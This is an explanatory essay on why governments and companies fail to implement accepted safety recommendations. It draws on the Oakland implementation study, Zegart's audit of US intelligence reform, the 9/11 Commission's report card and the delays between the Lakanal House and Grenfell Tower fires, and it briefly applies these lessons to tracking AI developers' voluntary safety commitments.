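# Why accepted safety recommendations go unimplemented, and how to track AI commitments

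## How a recommendation becomes a changed practice

A safety recommendation is an action that an inquiry, auditor or accident investigator asks a named body to take. The body usually responds in public and often accepts. But governments and companies regularly accept recommendations and then carry them out late, only in part or never, which public policy scholars call an implementation deficit. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and AI developers have promised many safety measures, and these promises can fail in most of the ways that accepted recommendations can.

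A recommendation can go unimplemented without anyone refusing it, as happened in Britain after a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009. In 2013 a coroner asked the government to review its fire-safety guidance for buildings. Ministers said a new edition would follow in 2016–17, but none had appeared by June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people.

### The chain from recommendation to outcome

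A recommendation like the one in the coroner's letter can lead to a safer building through several separate events: somebody makes the recommendation, the responsible body accepts it, people act on it, they keep acting on it, and safety improves. Implementation means that the body has taken the promised action and has it in use, not merely that it has planned, announced or begun it. The outcome is the improvement in safety, which may not follow even from full implementation.

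The wording of a recommendation can keep it from changing practice. A department asked to "review" a rule has complied once it holds a review, whether or not the rule changes. A recommendation can also go to a body that has neither the power nor the money to act on it.

Accepting a recommendation takes little effort and happens early in the process. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), the American scholars Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn wrote that implementation starts only once legislators have passed a law and committed funds, or a court has ruled and issued a decree. By that standard, a recommendation is usually still a proposal on the day it is accepted.

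The people who accepted the recommendation then pass the work to others who may have had no say in it. According to Hill and Hupe's textbook *Implementing Public Policy*, Van Meter and Van Horn thought three things about these implementers mattered: whether they understand the policy, whether they accept or reject it, and how strongly they feel about it. A progress report will have the same blank whether an inspector misreads a new rule or resents it, but misreading calls for training, while resentment calls for persuading or overruling the inspector.

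A practice that starts well can still lapse when the budget ends or the people who remember the accident retire. It can also last for decades without making anyone safer if the investigators misjudged the cause. Evidence that one step has happened is therefore little evidence that the next one will. A letter proves that a recommendation was accepted, and a budget line or a new rule shows that action has begun. Confirming sustained use takes repeated inspections. The effect on safety shows up, if at all, in accident figures, which many other things also affect.

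### Oakland and the arithmetic of agreement

The best-known study of how the middle of this chain fails is *Implementation*, by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky (1973). It examines a project of the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) outlines the plan, in which the agency would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand, and hire workers from minority groups. Funding was available, local actors seemed willing, and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened in practice.

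Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Parties had to keep to agreements after reaching them, and many offices had to give approvals. *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977) describes how the number of offices grew. Few of Oakland's unemployed had the skills that the planned projects required, so the projects needed training programmes, which brought in the Department of Labor. The EDA gave the job to a special task force of mostly young staff, but their colleagues in Washington did not share their urgency, and Miernyk saw no evidence that the task force sped anything up.

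Pressman and Wildavsky expressed this arithmetically. If a project needs $n$ independent agreements, each with probability $p$, the chance of getting all of them is $p^n$. A project that needs 70 agreements has about a 49% chance of getting them all if each is 99% likely, and about a 3% chance if each is 95% likely. At 95%, the chance of getting every agreement falls below 50% by the fourteenth.

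The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982. In Hill and Hupe's summary, she objected that officials and agencies usually deal with each other repeatedly, over the same matter and others, so someone who is refused can ask again. If every party who declines is approached once more, again with a 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, which raises the chance that all 70 succeed to about 84%.

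Bowen drew other tactics besides persistence from probability theory. Officials can bundle decisions. If they gathered the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance of passing, the project's chance would be about 60% without any retries. They can also approach the most likely supporters first, so that each agreement makes the next one easier to get. If each agreement halved the chance that the next party refused, the project would succeed about 90% of the time, however long the list. Or they can cut the parts of the plan that need the most agreements, though the result may then fall well short of what anyone recommended.

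The retry calculation is the best simple argument for following up on accepted recommendations, because the extra effort is so small. Seventy requests at 95% produce three or four refusals on average. Asking those three or four parties again raises the project's chance of success from 3% to 84%. The hard part is knowing which parties they are. Eugene Bardach, another early writer on implementation, admired a California politician named Frank Lanterman for doing this work in person. Hill and Hupe write that after getting a mental health reform passed, Lanterman involved himself in its implementation from day to day, clearing practical obstacles, influencing appointments and promoting further legislation where the reform needed it.

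The 3% and the 84% both depend on the assumption that each answer is independent of the others, so the 3% could be too low and the 84% too high. If one thing, such as a minister's backing, settled all 70 agreements at once, the project's chance would be 95% rather than 3%. Retries may help much less than the 84% suggests, since a party who refused for a reason will probably refuse again. If half of the refusals are firm and the other half are mishaps that a second approach can fix, one retry at each step raises the project's chance to about 16%, rather than 84%.

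Nobody has measured these probabilities. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the estimates and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011) observed that policy makers still commonly believed that more links reduce the chance of success, although researchers had hardly investigated the idea since Bowen's critique. The arithmetic is useful for showing where effort would help, but it cannot forecast how any particular recommendation will fare.

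Even the verdict on Oakland is less settled than the book's fame suggests. Miernyk reports that by the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million there on 53 projects. When the *New York Times* reviewed *Implementation* favourably, Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote in to protest that the terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. The figure was a self-report, since it came from the Port of Oakland, the body that owed the action. Miernyk tried to check it but could not, because the regular employment statistics covered a five-county labour market. Unemployment there rose from 5.0% in 1965 to 5.7% in 1972, but the effect of one terminal could not be isolated from that figure. Part of the disagreement may be about timing, since a project that seems to have failed after four years can employ people after seven.

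### Ambiguous policies and contested ones

Whether a second approach will work depends on why the first one failed. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that ambiguity and conflict explain much of how a policy's implementation will go. A policy is ambiguous when its goals, or the means of reaching them, are unclear. Matland defines conflict as arising when more than one organisation sees its interests at stake and their views are incompatible. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) sets out the four combinations of high and low ambiguity and conflict, and a research review, *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, gives an example of each.

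| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | *Administrative implementation.* A central authority knows what to do and has the means to get it done. Example: the eradication of smallpox. | *Political implementation.* The balance of power decides the result, and compliance does not come by itself. Example: public transit. |
| **High ambiguity** | *Experimental implementation.* Results depend on who takes part and differ from place to place. Example: Head Start, a US programme for young children. | *Symbolic implementation.* Local coalitions fight over what an abstract goal means. Example: youth employment agencies. |

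Matland treated ambiguity and conflict as matters of degree, so the boxes have no sharp borders. The Oakland case involved little conflict, according to its chroniclers, and the kind of persistence Bowen describes has its best chance in such cases. Where a policy is clear but contested, asking again does little unless the person asking has gained leverage since the last request.

Ambiguity is the worse of the two problems for anyone checking progress. An outsider can establish whether even a hostile agency has installed sprinklers, but not whether a friendly one has "strengthened its safety culture", because that phrase has no agreed meaning. Vague wording also makes a recommendation easier to accept, since each party can read its own preference into the text. The disagreement then emerges when somebody has to decide what the words require.

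Garashi and colleagues used the model to study how three Arab countries were implementing a shared guideline on monitoring the side effects of medicines. They interviewed 56 people in the national monitoring centres and the drug industry. Conflict was low in all three countries. In Jordan and Oman, where the systems worked better, most interviewees also found the policy clear, although opinion in Oman's industry was mixed. In Kuwait, where the system lagged, the staff of the national centre all called the policy clear, but many of the company employees who had to follow it disagreed. The study recorded perceptions, and the countries differed in other ways (only Jordan had put the policy into law), so it cannot prove that ambiguity held Kuwait back. Staff numbers do not explain the gap, though, because each national centre had five full-time employees. The Kuwaiti answers also suggest that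 the office responsible for a policy is a poor judge of whether its text is clear.

### Adoption, fidelity and sustainment

A second body of research developed largely apart from political science. *A comparative analysis of two streams of implementation research* (Roll, Moulton and Sandfort, 2017) cites a count of nearly 2,500 scholarly publications from 1985 to 2003 with "implementation" in the title or abstract. Of these, 72% appeared outside public administration, public policy and political science journals. Part of this research became implementation science, the study of how programmes backed by good evidence come into routine use, very often in health care.

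Implementation research is most useful here for its vocabulary. In 2011 the American researcher Enola Proctor and colleagues listed eight things that a study of implementation could measure, including three that people loosely call "doing it". Adoption is the decision to use a new practice, or the first attempt at it. Fidelity is how closely people follow the practice as it was designed. Sustainment, which Proctor's group called sustainability, is whether the practice lasts as part of normal operations. They kept all of these separate from the effect on patients because, when patients do not get better, a hospital needs to know whether the treatment is bad or staff delivered a good treatment badly.

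Suppose an AI developer promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. It has adopted the practice once it has tested one model. Fidelity depends on whether it ran the tests it described and finished them before release. Sustainment depends on whether it still does this for the fifth or sixth model, when a competitor is about to launch and the testing team has asked for three more weeks. A yes-or-no entry for "conducts pre-release testing" would not distinguish between adoption, fidelity and sustainment. Penetration, another of Proctor's terms, is how far a practice has spread through an organisation, which here would mean whether the developer tests all its models or only the best-known ones.

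### When the promiser writes the text

That testing promise is a commitment, an action that a company or government has publicly promised to take, whether or not anyone recommended it. A company's voluntary commitment should in some respects be easier to fulfil than an outside recommendation. The company chose it, so there should be little conflict over the goal, and one management controls most of the steps, so far fewer agreements are needed than in Oakland.

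The difficulties arise because a company writes its own promise, whereas someone outside the body that must act decides what a recommendation asks for. The company can promise something it already does, or use wording so loose that no later conduct would clearly break the promise. It also judges whether it has complied, usually from internal evidence that nobody else can see, so the public record may consist only of self-reports.

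A company can also change the text of its commitment. When a government goes back on a recommendation it accepted, the investigator's original words remain, and anyone can compare them with what happened. A company that rewrites its own promise immediately complies with the new version. This applies to safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A rewrite can be an improvement. Wildavsky himself came to doubt that implementation means faithfully carrying out a fixed plan, and in a later edition of the Oakland book he and Giandomenico Majone described it as an evolution, in which people revise a policy as they learn from carrying it out. Keeping an outdated test only because a developer once promised it would help nobody. But readers can tell learning from backsliding only if they have the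 old wording and a reason for the change.

Someone has to make the retries Bowen describes. Whoever issued a recommendation can write again to ask what became of it, and has some claim to an answer. When a company makes a voluntary promise, nobody outside the company has that claim unless a law or contract gives them one.

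## US intelligence reform before and after September 11

Commissions of inquiry usually disband soon after they report, leaving nobody responsible for checking what becomes of their advice. For *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart checked what had become of a decade of proposals to reform US intelligence. She collected twelve unclassified studies published between the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 and the al-Qaeda attacks of September 11, 2001. Six came from commissions, three from think tanks and three from within government. Together they made 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the other intelligence agencies.

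By the day of the attacks, the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations (10%) and partly carried out 30 (9%). It had acted on seven more to an unknown extent. Zegart found no action on the remaining 268 (79%). The book says that several of the 35 only called for more study of a problem, and Zegart said in *9/11*, a 2007 blog post, that most of them did.

### How Zegart assigned each status

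Zegart started with fourteen studies that congressional investigators had listed in 2002. She excluded those that were classified, appeared after the attacks or dealt with agencies outside her scope, which left seven. She found five more through interviews and a directory of government advisory bodies. The twelve studies contained 559 recommendations, and she removed 20 that proposed no usable action or dealt narrowly with cost savings.

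She then consulted government documents and, between June 2003 and January 2005, interviewed people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies concerned. The interviewees rated each recommendation as fully implemented, partially implemented or not implemented, or said they did not know. Zegart based each recommendation's status on at least two sources and recorded the more generous answer when they disagreed. She dropped another 25 recommendations because she could not determine from three key sources what had happened to them.

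These rules favour the agencies. Even if all 25 of the dropped recommendations had concerned intelligence and the agencies had fully implemented every one, the success rate would rise only from 10% to 16%. Lack of time explains little of the low rate, since at most 42 of the 340 recommendations date from 2000 or 2001.

The count has weaknesses. It gives a minor instruction the same weight as a major restructuring, and it includes some ideas several times. Six of the twelve panels, for instance, wanted intelligence officers to spend time working in other agencies. It also leaves out useful changes that no panel had proposed, such as the special unit that the CIA created in 1996 to track Osama bin Laden. Zegart recorded whether anyone acted on a recommendation but not whether anyone had agreed to, so 79% is not a failure rate for accepted recommendations. The FBI's 1998 strategic plan, which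 supplied 54 of the 340 recommendations, comes closest to acceptance because the Bureau was setting tasks for itself.

### Three obstacles to reform

Zegart's explanation begins inside the agencies. Managers work with incomplete information, specialised divisions do not know what the others are doing, and habits become harder to change over time. Agencies also seldom close for being badly run, whereas firms can go bankrupt. Nine of the twelve panels wanted stronger human intelligence, meaning information from spies rather than from satellites or intercepted signals. George Tenet, who as director of central intelligence ran the CIA and nominally coordinated the other agencies, agreed and made rebuilding the CIA's clandestine service a priority. Yet most of its officers went on posing as embassy staff and looking for recruits at diplomatic receptions, which had worked against Soviet officials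 but offered little chance of meeting anyone in al-Qaeda. Former officers told Zegart that the number working under other kinds of cover stayed flat from 1990 to 2001. Outside opposition cannot account for failures like this, since the CIA took no action on 21 of the 23 recommendations it could have carried out alone.

Other reforms depended on officials who had nothing to gain by helping. Three panels recommended that officers serve in a second agency before promotion to the senior ranks, and in the late 1990s Tenet ordered this. But he controlled staff and money only at the CIA, while eight of the thirteen intelligence agencies belonged to the Defense Department. A defence intelligence official told Zegart that only 3% of the candidates for promotion met the new requirement, so his agency could either seek a waiver or disregard the order. "We ignored it," the official said. "What was the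 downside? Nothing." A president could have insisted, but reorganising intelligence wins few votes and makes enemies in the Pentagon. George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush issued 555 executive orders between them before the attacks, but none of the three presidents used one to force through a reform of the agencies.

The third obstacle is the division of power in Washington, where a bill must get past several committees in both houses of Congress. In 1996 the House intelligence committee proposed giving the director much more control over budgets and staff in all the agencies. The Defense Department, which controlled most of the money, objected, and the committees responsible for the armed forces stripped the main provisions from both the House and Senate versions. The law that passed created four management posts to help the director, but by 2004 only two had ever been filled.

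### Whether the reforms would have prevented the attacks

The audit shows that the agencies mostly did not do what the panels advised, but not whether the advice would have stopped the hijackers. The security scholars Joshua Rovner and Austin Long raised that question in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with Zegart about an earlier version of her argument, published as an article. They called her model of bureaucratic inertia compelling but said that she had assumed, without justification, that a new threat requires a new organisation. They also thought she preferred centralisation whatever the circumstances. In their view, the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the coming attacks, which made September 11 a national failure rather than an intelligence failure. If they are right, the attacks could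 have happened even if the government had implemented all 340 recommendations.

In a blog post, Zegart responded to a related charge, that she had identified the agencies' flaws with hindsight. She pointed out that the panels had made their diagnoses before the attacks, and that 84% of their recommendations dealt with four problems: information sharing, coordination, priority setting and human intelligence. The official inquiries after the attacks judged the same four to be crucial. This answers the hindsight charge fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to Rovner and Long, because a panel can identify a real problem and still recommend a remedy that does not work.

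The history in Zegart's book partly supports each side. In a 1995 joint estimate, the agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed civil aviation, Wall Street and the White House among the possible targets, which fits Rovner and Long's account. But in January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, held a US visa, and it did not put him on the watch list or tell the FBI about the visa until nineteen days before the attacks. An FBI agent whose informant had known al-Mihdhar and a second hijacker in San Diego later testified that the CIA's information "would have made a huge difference". That was a guess made after the event, and Zegart writes that nobody will ever know whether the attacks were preventable. The case still shows how better information sharing could have led to a better outcome, whereas many of the other recommendations had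 no such obvious way of changing the outcome.

Whether a recommendation was implemented and whether it helped should therefore be judged separately. Nine panels asked for more human intelligence, while a tenth, convened by the 20th Century Fund, asked for less. A count of completed recommendations would rise in either case, without showing which change made the country safer. Meeting a target can even do harm. In 1996 the head of the CIA reported that the intelligence agencies were on schedule to cut their staff by 23% over the decade. The CIA had made its share of the cuts through attrition, without a plan for keeping the skills it needed, and in 1995 it trained only 25 new clandestine officers.

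### The 9/11 Commission's 41 recommendations

The 9/11 Commission, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats that investigated the attacks, made 41 recommendations in July 2004. *How to Do It?*, the report's chapter on reorganising the government, calls for five main changes: a national counterterrorism centre, a single director for all the intelligence agencies, a shared information network, stronger oversight by Congress, and a stronger FBI and homeland defence. In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence separate from the head of the CIA.

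The budget official James Schlesinger had suggested the idea in 1971, according to *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) by Philip Zelikow, the Commission's former executive director. It made no progress for decades because the Pentagon controlled most of the intelligence budget, and the debate narrowed to how much influence the CIA director should have over that budget. Anyone auditing Schlesinger's proposal before 2004 would have recorded it as a failure.

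After the Commission closed in August 2004, its ten members set up a private non-profit, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for the 41 recommendations. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes the chair, Thomas Kean, and the vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, running it from a Washington office with a tiny staff. Bowen's arithmetic supports this kind of persistence, but the former commissioners could no longer make anyone answer them. On December 5, 2005, Kean, Hamilton and colleagues published a report card, the *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations*, and the project shut down at the end of that month.

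| Grade | Number | Example, with the former commissioners' reason |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | *Terrorist financing.* Key countries were cooperating, though two US departments were fighting over territory. |
| B+ to B− | 12 | *Director of national intelligence.* The framework was in place, but the director had yet to use his powers boldly. |
| C+ to C− | 9 | *National security workforce at the FBI.* There was progress, but it was too slow. |
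| D | 12 | *Privacy and civil liberties board.* It had no staff, no office and no meetings, and the Senate had not confirmed its leaders. |
| F | 5 | *Screening of airline passengers.* There had been few improvements since just after the attacks. |
| Incomplete | 2 | *New missions for the CIA director.* Reforms were under way, but their results were not yet visible. |

PBS NewsHour's *9/11 Commission Report Finds U.S. Unprepared for Terror Attack* (2005) opened with the line that the government had received "more F's than A's". There were five F's and one A, but 13 of the 41 grades were B− or better. The grades also measured different things. The F for distributing homeland security money without regard to risk would have become an A if Congress had passed one pending provision, so that grade depended on legislation. The B for Afghanistan partly reflected conditions in a foreign country.

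On intelligence, the former commissioners distinguished new posts from changed behaviour. They gave a B for creating the director of national intelligence and a D for information sharing across government. They explained that putting people in charge of sharing was not enough without resources, presidential backing and rules that compelled agencies to share.

A day after the report card appeared, Richard Falkenrath of the Brookings Institution attacked it in *9/11 Commission* (2005). The Commission had been able to read secret documents and compel sworn testimony, but the private project could not, and Falkenrath questioned the basis for its verdict on the inner workings of the FBI. He also asked whether the grades measured "genuine progress, or merely its fealty to their recommendations". His first objection is strong for the FBI but weak for much of the rest, since anyone could check, for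 example, whether the Senate had confirmed the leaders of the privacy board. The second applies to any follow-up by the people who wrote the recommendations, because they are unlikely to conclude that one of them was a mistake.

The ten former commissioners met again as private citizens for the tenth anniversary of their report. In *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States* (2014), Slade Gorton, Bob Kerrey and their colleagues wrote that most of the recommendations had become law or policy, though that does not mean they were all in use. They also noted that there had been no attack in the United States approaching the scale of September 11 since. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the reforms, because there was also a military campaign against al-Qaeda abroad during those years. In 2007, Zegart had seen little evidence that better intelligence was the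 reason there had been no such attack.

### Why Congress did not reform its own oversight

The clearest failure was in congressional oversight, which only Congress could fix. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security reported to 88 committees and subcommittees. The Commission wanted far fewer, but by 2014 there were 92, according to Gorton and colleagues. The 2005 report card gave Congress a B for its first steps on homeland security committees, but a D for intelligence oversight because the defence committees still had more power over the agencies than the intelligence committees did.

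Zegart's account of self-interest fits this case best. Voters rarely notice how committees divide their work, but a member whose committee gives up a subject loses influence over it. The change needs the votes of the members who would lose influence. When an agency refuses to reform, Congress can pass a law, as it did in 2004, but nobody outside Congress can make it rearrange its own committees.

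Secrecy helped to protect the arrangement. Zelikow explains that defence subcommittees controlled the money for intelligence, even the CIA's, supposedly to hide it from public view. The Commission wanted the government to publish the total so that Congress could pass a separate intelligence budget and judge the spending. This recommendation got an F in 2005. The government later carried it out, and by 2012 Zelikow could cite a public figure of $55 billion a year for the national intelligence programme. But in 2014 the former commissioners reported that Congress still had not made the funding reforms that publication was meant to make possible.

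### Which studies led to change

In *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (2005), written for the CIA, Michael Warner and J. Kenneth McDonald compared 14 official studies of US intelligence. They judged that only four had substantial success in promoting the changes they proposed: the 1949 Dulles Report, the 1971 Schlesinger Report, the 1976 report of Senator Frank Church's committee and the 9/11 Commission's report.

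Powerful sponsors and war both helped reforms get adopted. The National Security Council, which advises the president, commissioned the Dulles and Schlesinger reports, and Dulles and Schlesinger each later became director of central intelligence. The Dulles Report had little influence until the Korean War broke out almost 18 months later, when a new director, Walter Bedell Smith, used it to rebuild the CIA. The 9/11 Commission held public hearings in an election season, during fighting in Iraq. The Church committee, which investigated abuses by the agencies, reported in peacetime, and Warner and McDonald think that the timing weakened it. Its main effect was indirect, through the permanent intelligence committees that Congress created afterwards.

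The third pattern is that the most influential studies had generally moved power towards the director of central intelligence, the defence secretary's office or both, so at least one strong official had a reason to carry out their recommendations. The Aspin-Brown Commission of 1996 lacked that advantage. The president and Congress had set it up jointly, but it reported in peacetime and promised not to disturb the basic relationship between the director and the Pentagon. According to Zelikow, the legislation that followed did little to change the balance of power.

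Fourteen cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, especially since several often occurred together. But the cases do help explain why Congress created a director with power over all the agencies in 2004, when such a reform had been unobtainable in 1996. Zegart's three obstacles cannot explain this change by themselves, because they are permanent features of American government. By 2004, the attacks and the election had made it riskier for politicians to refuse the reform. The new law also took power from the agencies while leaving the congressional committees' power intact.

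## British public inquiries and the Grenfell Tower fire

After a disaster or scandal, British ministers often set up a public inquiry to establish what happened and recommend how to prevent it from happening again. Coroners, who hold inquests into violent or unexplained deaths, can also write to ministers about preventing further deaths. Neither an inquiry nor a coroner can force the government to act on a recommendation.

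The events between the Lakanal House fire and the Grenfell Tower fire are unusually well documented, because the Grenfell Tower Inquiry questioned the officials and ministers involved and read their emails. Most of the delay in acting on safety recommendations came from ordinary office problems, such as bad briefings, staff shortages and competing projects.

### The coroner's letter and the government's reply

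The Lakanal House fire in July 2009 spread down the building as well as up, which was unusual. The housing department had the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing and research organisation, investigate the fire, but ended the work within a month. Eleven days after the fire, Brian Martin, the official mainly responsible for the fire-safety guidance, wrote that he saw no need to change it. That November, BRE tested panels from the building's outside walls for the police and the London Fire Brigade. The panels burned strongly, and flaming debris fell from some of them. The brigade's commissioner suggested telling housing providers across the country to check their tower blocks for faulty panels, but the department sent them a general reminder of the guidance instead.

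When the inquests ended on March 28, 2013, the coroner wrote to Eric Pickles, the secretary of state. Her letter covered firefighting, fire risk assessments, fitting sprinklers in existing high-rise flats, and Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting the fire-safety requirements of the Building Regulations. She called the guidance "a most difficult document to use" and asked his department to review it so that it dealt clearly with fire spreading over outside walls, made sense to people without specialist knowledge, and helped those refurbishing older housing.

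Martin, who had defended the guidance at the inquests, drafted most of the advice to ministers on how to answer the coroner. He attributed her criticism to confused expert evidence and attached her letter without summarising her three requests. He advised a full review of the fire-safety rules, with a new edition in 2016 or 2017. He later accepted that her first request had been narrow, but nobody offered ministers the option of dealing with outside walls first.

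Pickles replied on May 20. He promised the new edition but did not say whether he accepted her recommendations, and his department never settled the question. Pickles told the Inquiry that he thought he had accepted the first one. Martin at first said the same, but in June 2014 he had told a minister that the department had rejected it. Martin's superior, Bob Ledsome, said the recommendation "was not absolutely accepted or absolutely rejected".

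In the same month as his reply, Pickles wrote to the Welsh Government to criticise its new law requiring sprinklers in new homes, saying it added to the regulatory burden on the housing market.

### How the review slipped

Over the next three years, officials repeatedly moved the completion date.

| Date | Document | When the work would finish |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Pickles's reply to the coroner | New edition in 2016 or 2017 |
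| March 2015 | Department's internal plan | Research by early 2017, with the review continuing through 2018 |
| September 2015 | Advice to ministers | Simpler guidance by October 2017, technical review by October 2019 |
| April 2016 | Advice to a junior minister | Revised guidance by mid-2018, revised regulations in 2019 |
| October 2016 | Briefing for a new junior minister | "During this parliament", which he took to mean by 2020 |

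Four junior ministers were responsible for the task in turn between the coroner's letter and the Grenfell fire. The second, Stephen Williams, did not believe he had read her letter. The third, James Wharton, saw a picture of the Lakanal House fire in his introductory slides, but apparently nobody discussed it with him. The fourth, Gavin Barwell, understood from officials that the department had carried out her three most urgent recommendations, and concluded that the remaining one could wait. Richard Harral, who became head of technical policy in January 2014, never clearly understood which changes she had asked for.

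The government's campaign against red tape also slowed the work. From January 2013, the "one in, two out" rule required departments to offset each new regulation with larger cuts elsewhere. Officials believed the rule covered even a clearer rewording of the guidance, because builders would have to spend time learning the new text. In 2015 Ledsome and Harral therefore proposed merging the review into a much larger one, in which cuts to some rules could balance additions to others. Pickles told the Inquiry that applying the policy to building regulations would have been "ludicrous", but the Inquiry rejected his evidence because the department's documents contradicted it. The government introduced an exemption for fire safety after Grenfell, but nobody had asked for one before the fire.

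In Pressman and Wildavsky's terms, the merger increased the number of agreements the review needed. Officials could not start it properly until ministers approved a discussion paper. That paper was delayed while new ministers settled in, and then until a white paper on housing came out in February 2017. Barwell approved the discussion paper on April 18, but Ledsome and Harral said the approval never reached them, and an election intervened. Research that Martin had commissioned for the review arrived in February 2015, but the department did not publish it until February 2019. None of it covered fire spreading over external walls, though Pickles had assumed it did.

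A group of members of Parliament (MPs) and peers interested in fire safety tried the persistence that Bowen recommended, writing to the department at least 14 times between March 2014 and April 2017. Several of their letters warned about combustible materials. But asking again works badly when the same person keeps deciding the answer, and ministers relied on Martin to advise them on the group's letters and draft replies. In November 2014 he wrote to a colleague about the group's secretary: "we'll do it when we're ready".

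The team was also understaffed. In 2006 the building regulations division had 14 construction professionals, but by 2015 it had five technical specialists and more work. Melanie Dawes, who became the department's top civil servant that year, had never heard of Lakanal House. The department had no procedure for recording coroners' recommendations or tracking progress on them. A simple register might have shown ministers that the promised date had slipped, but it would not have provided more staff or changed Martin's view that the work was not urgent.

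### Whether a prompt review would have prevented Grenfell

In April 2025 Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that acting on the coroner's recommendations could have avoided the loss of life at Grenfell (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). The Grenfell Tower Inquiry was more cautious, finding that lessons from Lakanal House "might have improved" the rules before the tower's refurbishment.

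The dates support the cautious version. The refurbishment ended in mid-2016, so the new edition Pickles had promised for 2016 or 2017 would probably have come too late to affect the choice of cladding. Only the quicker, narrower review that the coroner wanted could have been finished in time.

Clearer wording might not have been enough either. The guidance accepted external panels rated Class 0, a rating that depends on how the surface behaves in a fire and not on whether the material underneath can burn. In 2001 BRE had tested a wall of Class 0 aluminium panels with a plastic core, the type later used on Grenfell Tower, and the result was catastrophic. Clearer guidance that kept Class 0 could have made it easier to choose dangerous panels. The review could have protected the tower only if it had led officials to question the standard. The Inquiry thought that any official who read the coroner's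 letter properly would have questioned it, since the department already knew of concerns about Class 0.

### Why nobody had to check

The delay after Lakanal House followed an inquest, but public inquiries have the same weakness. *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, published by the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee in September 2024, explains why. A British inquiry, like the American commissions, disbands when it reports. Ministers do not have to act on its recommendations or explain why they reject them, and nobody systematically checks whether they carry out the ones they accept.

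Parliament can check whether inquiry recommendations are implemented, but it rarely has. Lord Aberdare, a member of the committee, told the Lords that select committees had reviewed the implementation of recommendations from only six of 68 inquiries since 1990. In the same debate Baroness Bottomley, a former health secretary, recalled the private inquiry she had set up into Beverley Allitt, a nurse who murdered patients. She thought its recommendations were excellent, but she had moved to another job. When another nurse was convicted of murdering babies and people asked her what had become of the recommendations, she answered, "I don't know".

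In 2014, a Lords committee made 33 recommendations for improving public inquiries, and the government accepted 19. Lord Norton of Louth, who chaired the 2024 committee, said that as far as the committee could tell, none of the 19 had led to action. Ministers had promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed, but they never did.

The National Audit Office had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. It found that no organisation in government or Parliament was responsible for tracking whether inquiry recommendations were implemented, according to Public Finance's *Government spends at least £239m on inquiries since 2005* (2018). It also found that departments varied in how openly they reported what they had done. Its report, *Investigation into government funded inquiries*, covered 26 inquiries that had finished since 2005, which took 40 months on average and cost at least £239 million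 in total. Eight of the inquiries it examined had made recommendations, according to New Law Journal's *Inquiries under scrutiny* (2018), and Rutter (2018), in *NAO*, reported that the government had accepted about 45% of those recommendations.

The auditors also looked at what had followed the 2014 report. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Justice had promised improvements, such as sharing good practice and publishing guidance, but the auditors found that "[n]one of these commitments have been fulfilled." Baroness Hamwee read out this finding in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2005 Debate* (2018).

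The 2024 committee repeated 26 of the 33 recommendations to the government. In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (February 2025), ministers accepted nine of the 26, partly accepted one, refused six and were still considering eight. They said they had already implemented the other two, which concerned keeping former inquiry staff's contact details and collecting the procedures inquiries had used. They described several more as existing practice. If that is right, "none implemented" is a more accurate description of the law than of what officials do.

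The reply also shows how little "accepting" a recommendation can mean. The committee noted that in 2014 the government had committed to four of the 26 recommendations, including one to let inquiries take written evidence directly from witnesses rather than through their solicitors. Eleven years later, in 2025, all four were only "under consideration". Two of the nine accepted recommendations carry a note that they are for Parliament.

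### Thirty years of healthcare inquiries

Many public inquiries have examined health care, and some investigated similar failings. The Thirlwall Inquiry is examining events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the nurse Lucy Letby worked before her conviction for murdering babies. Its terms of reference include whether the National Health Service (NHS) had implemented earlier inquiries' recommendations on culture and governance, and with what effect. Its lawyers therefore compiled a table of past recommendations and what had become of them. According to the inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*, the table covers thirty inquiries in England and Wales over thirty years. One of them, into children's heart surgery in Bristol, made 198 recommendations.

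The lawyers relied on whatever public evidence of implementation they could find. This method can miss changes that nobody announced, and it can count a policy as implemented when hospital staff ignore it. The Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) published an updated version in February 2026 with notes on implementation by the health department and NHS England. The notes may fill gaps, but they are self-reports and do not establish whether practice on the wards has changed. A new inquiry had to reconstruct this history, although the health department could have kept a record from the start.

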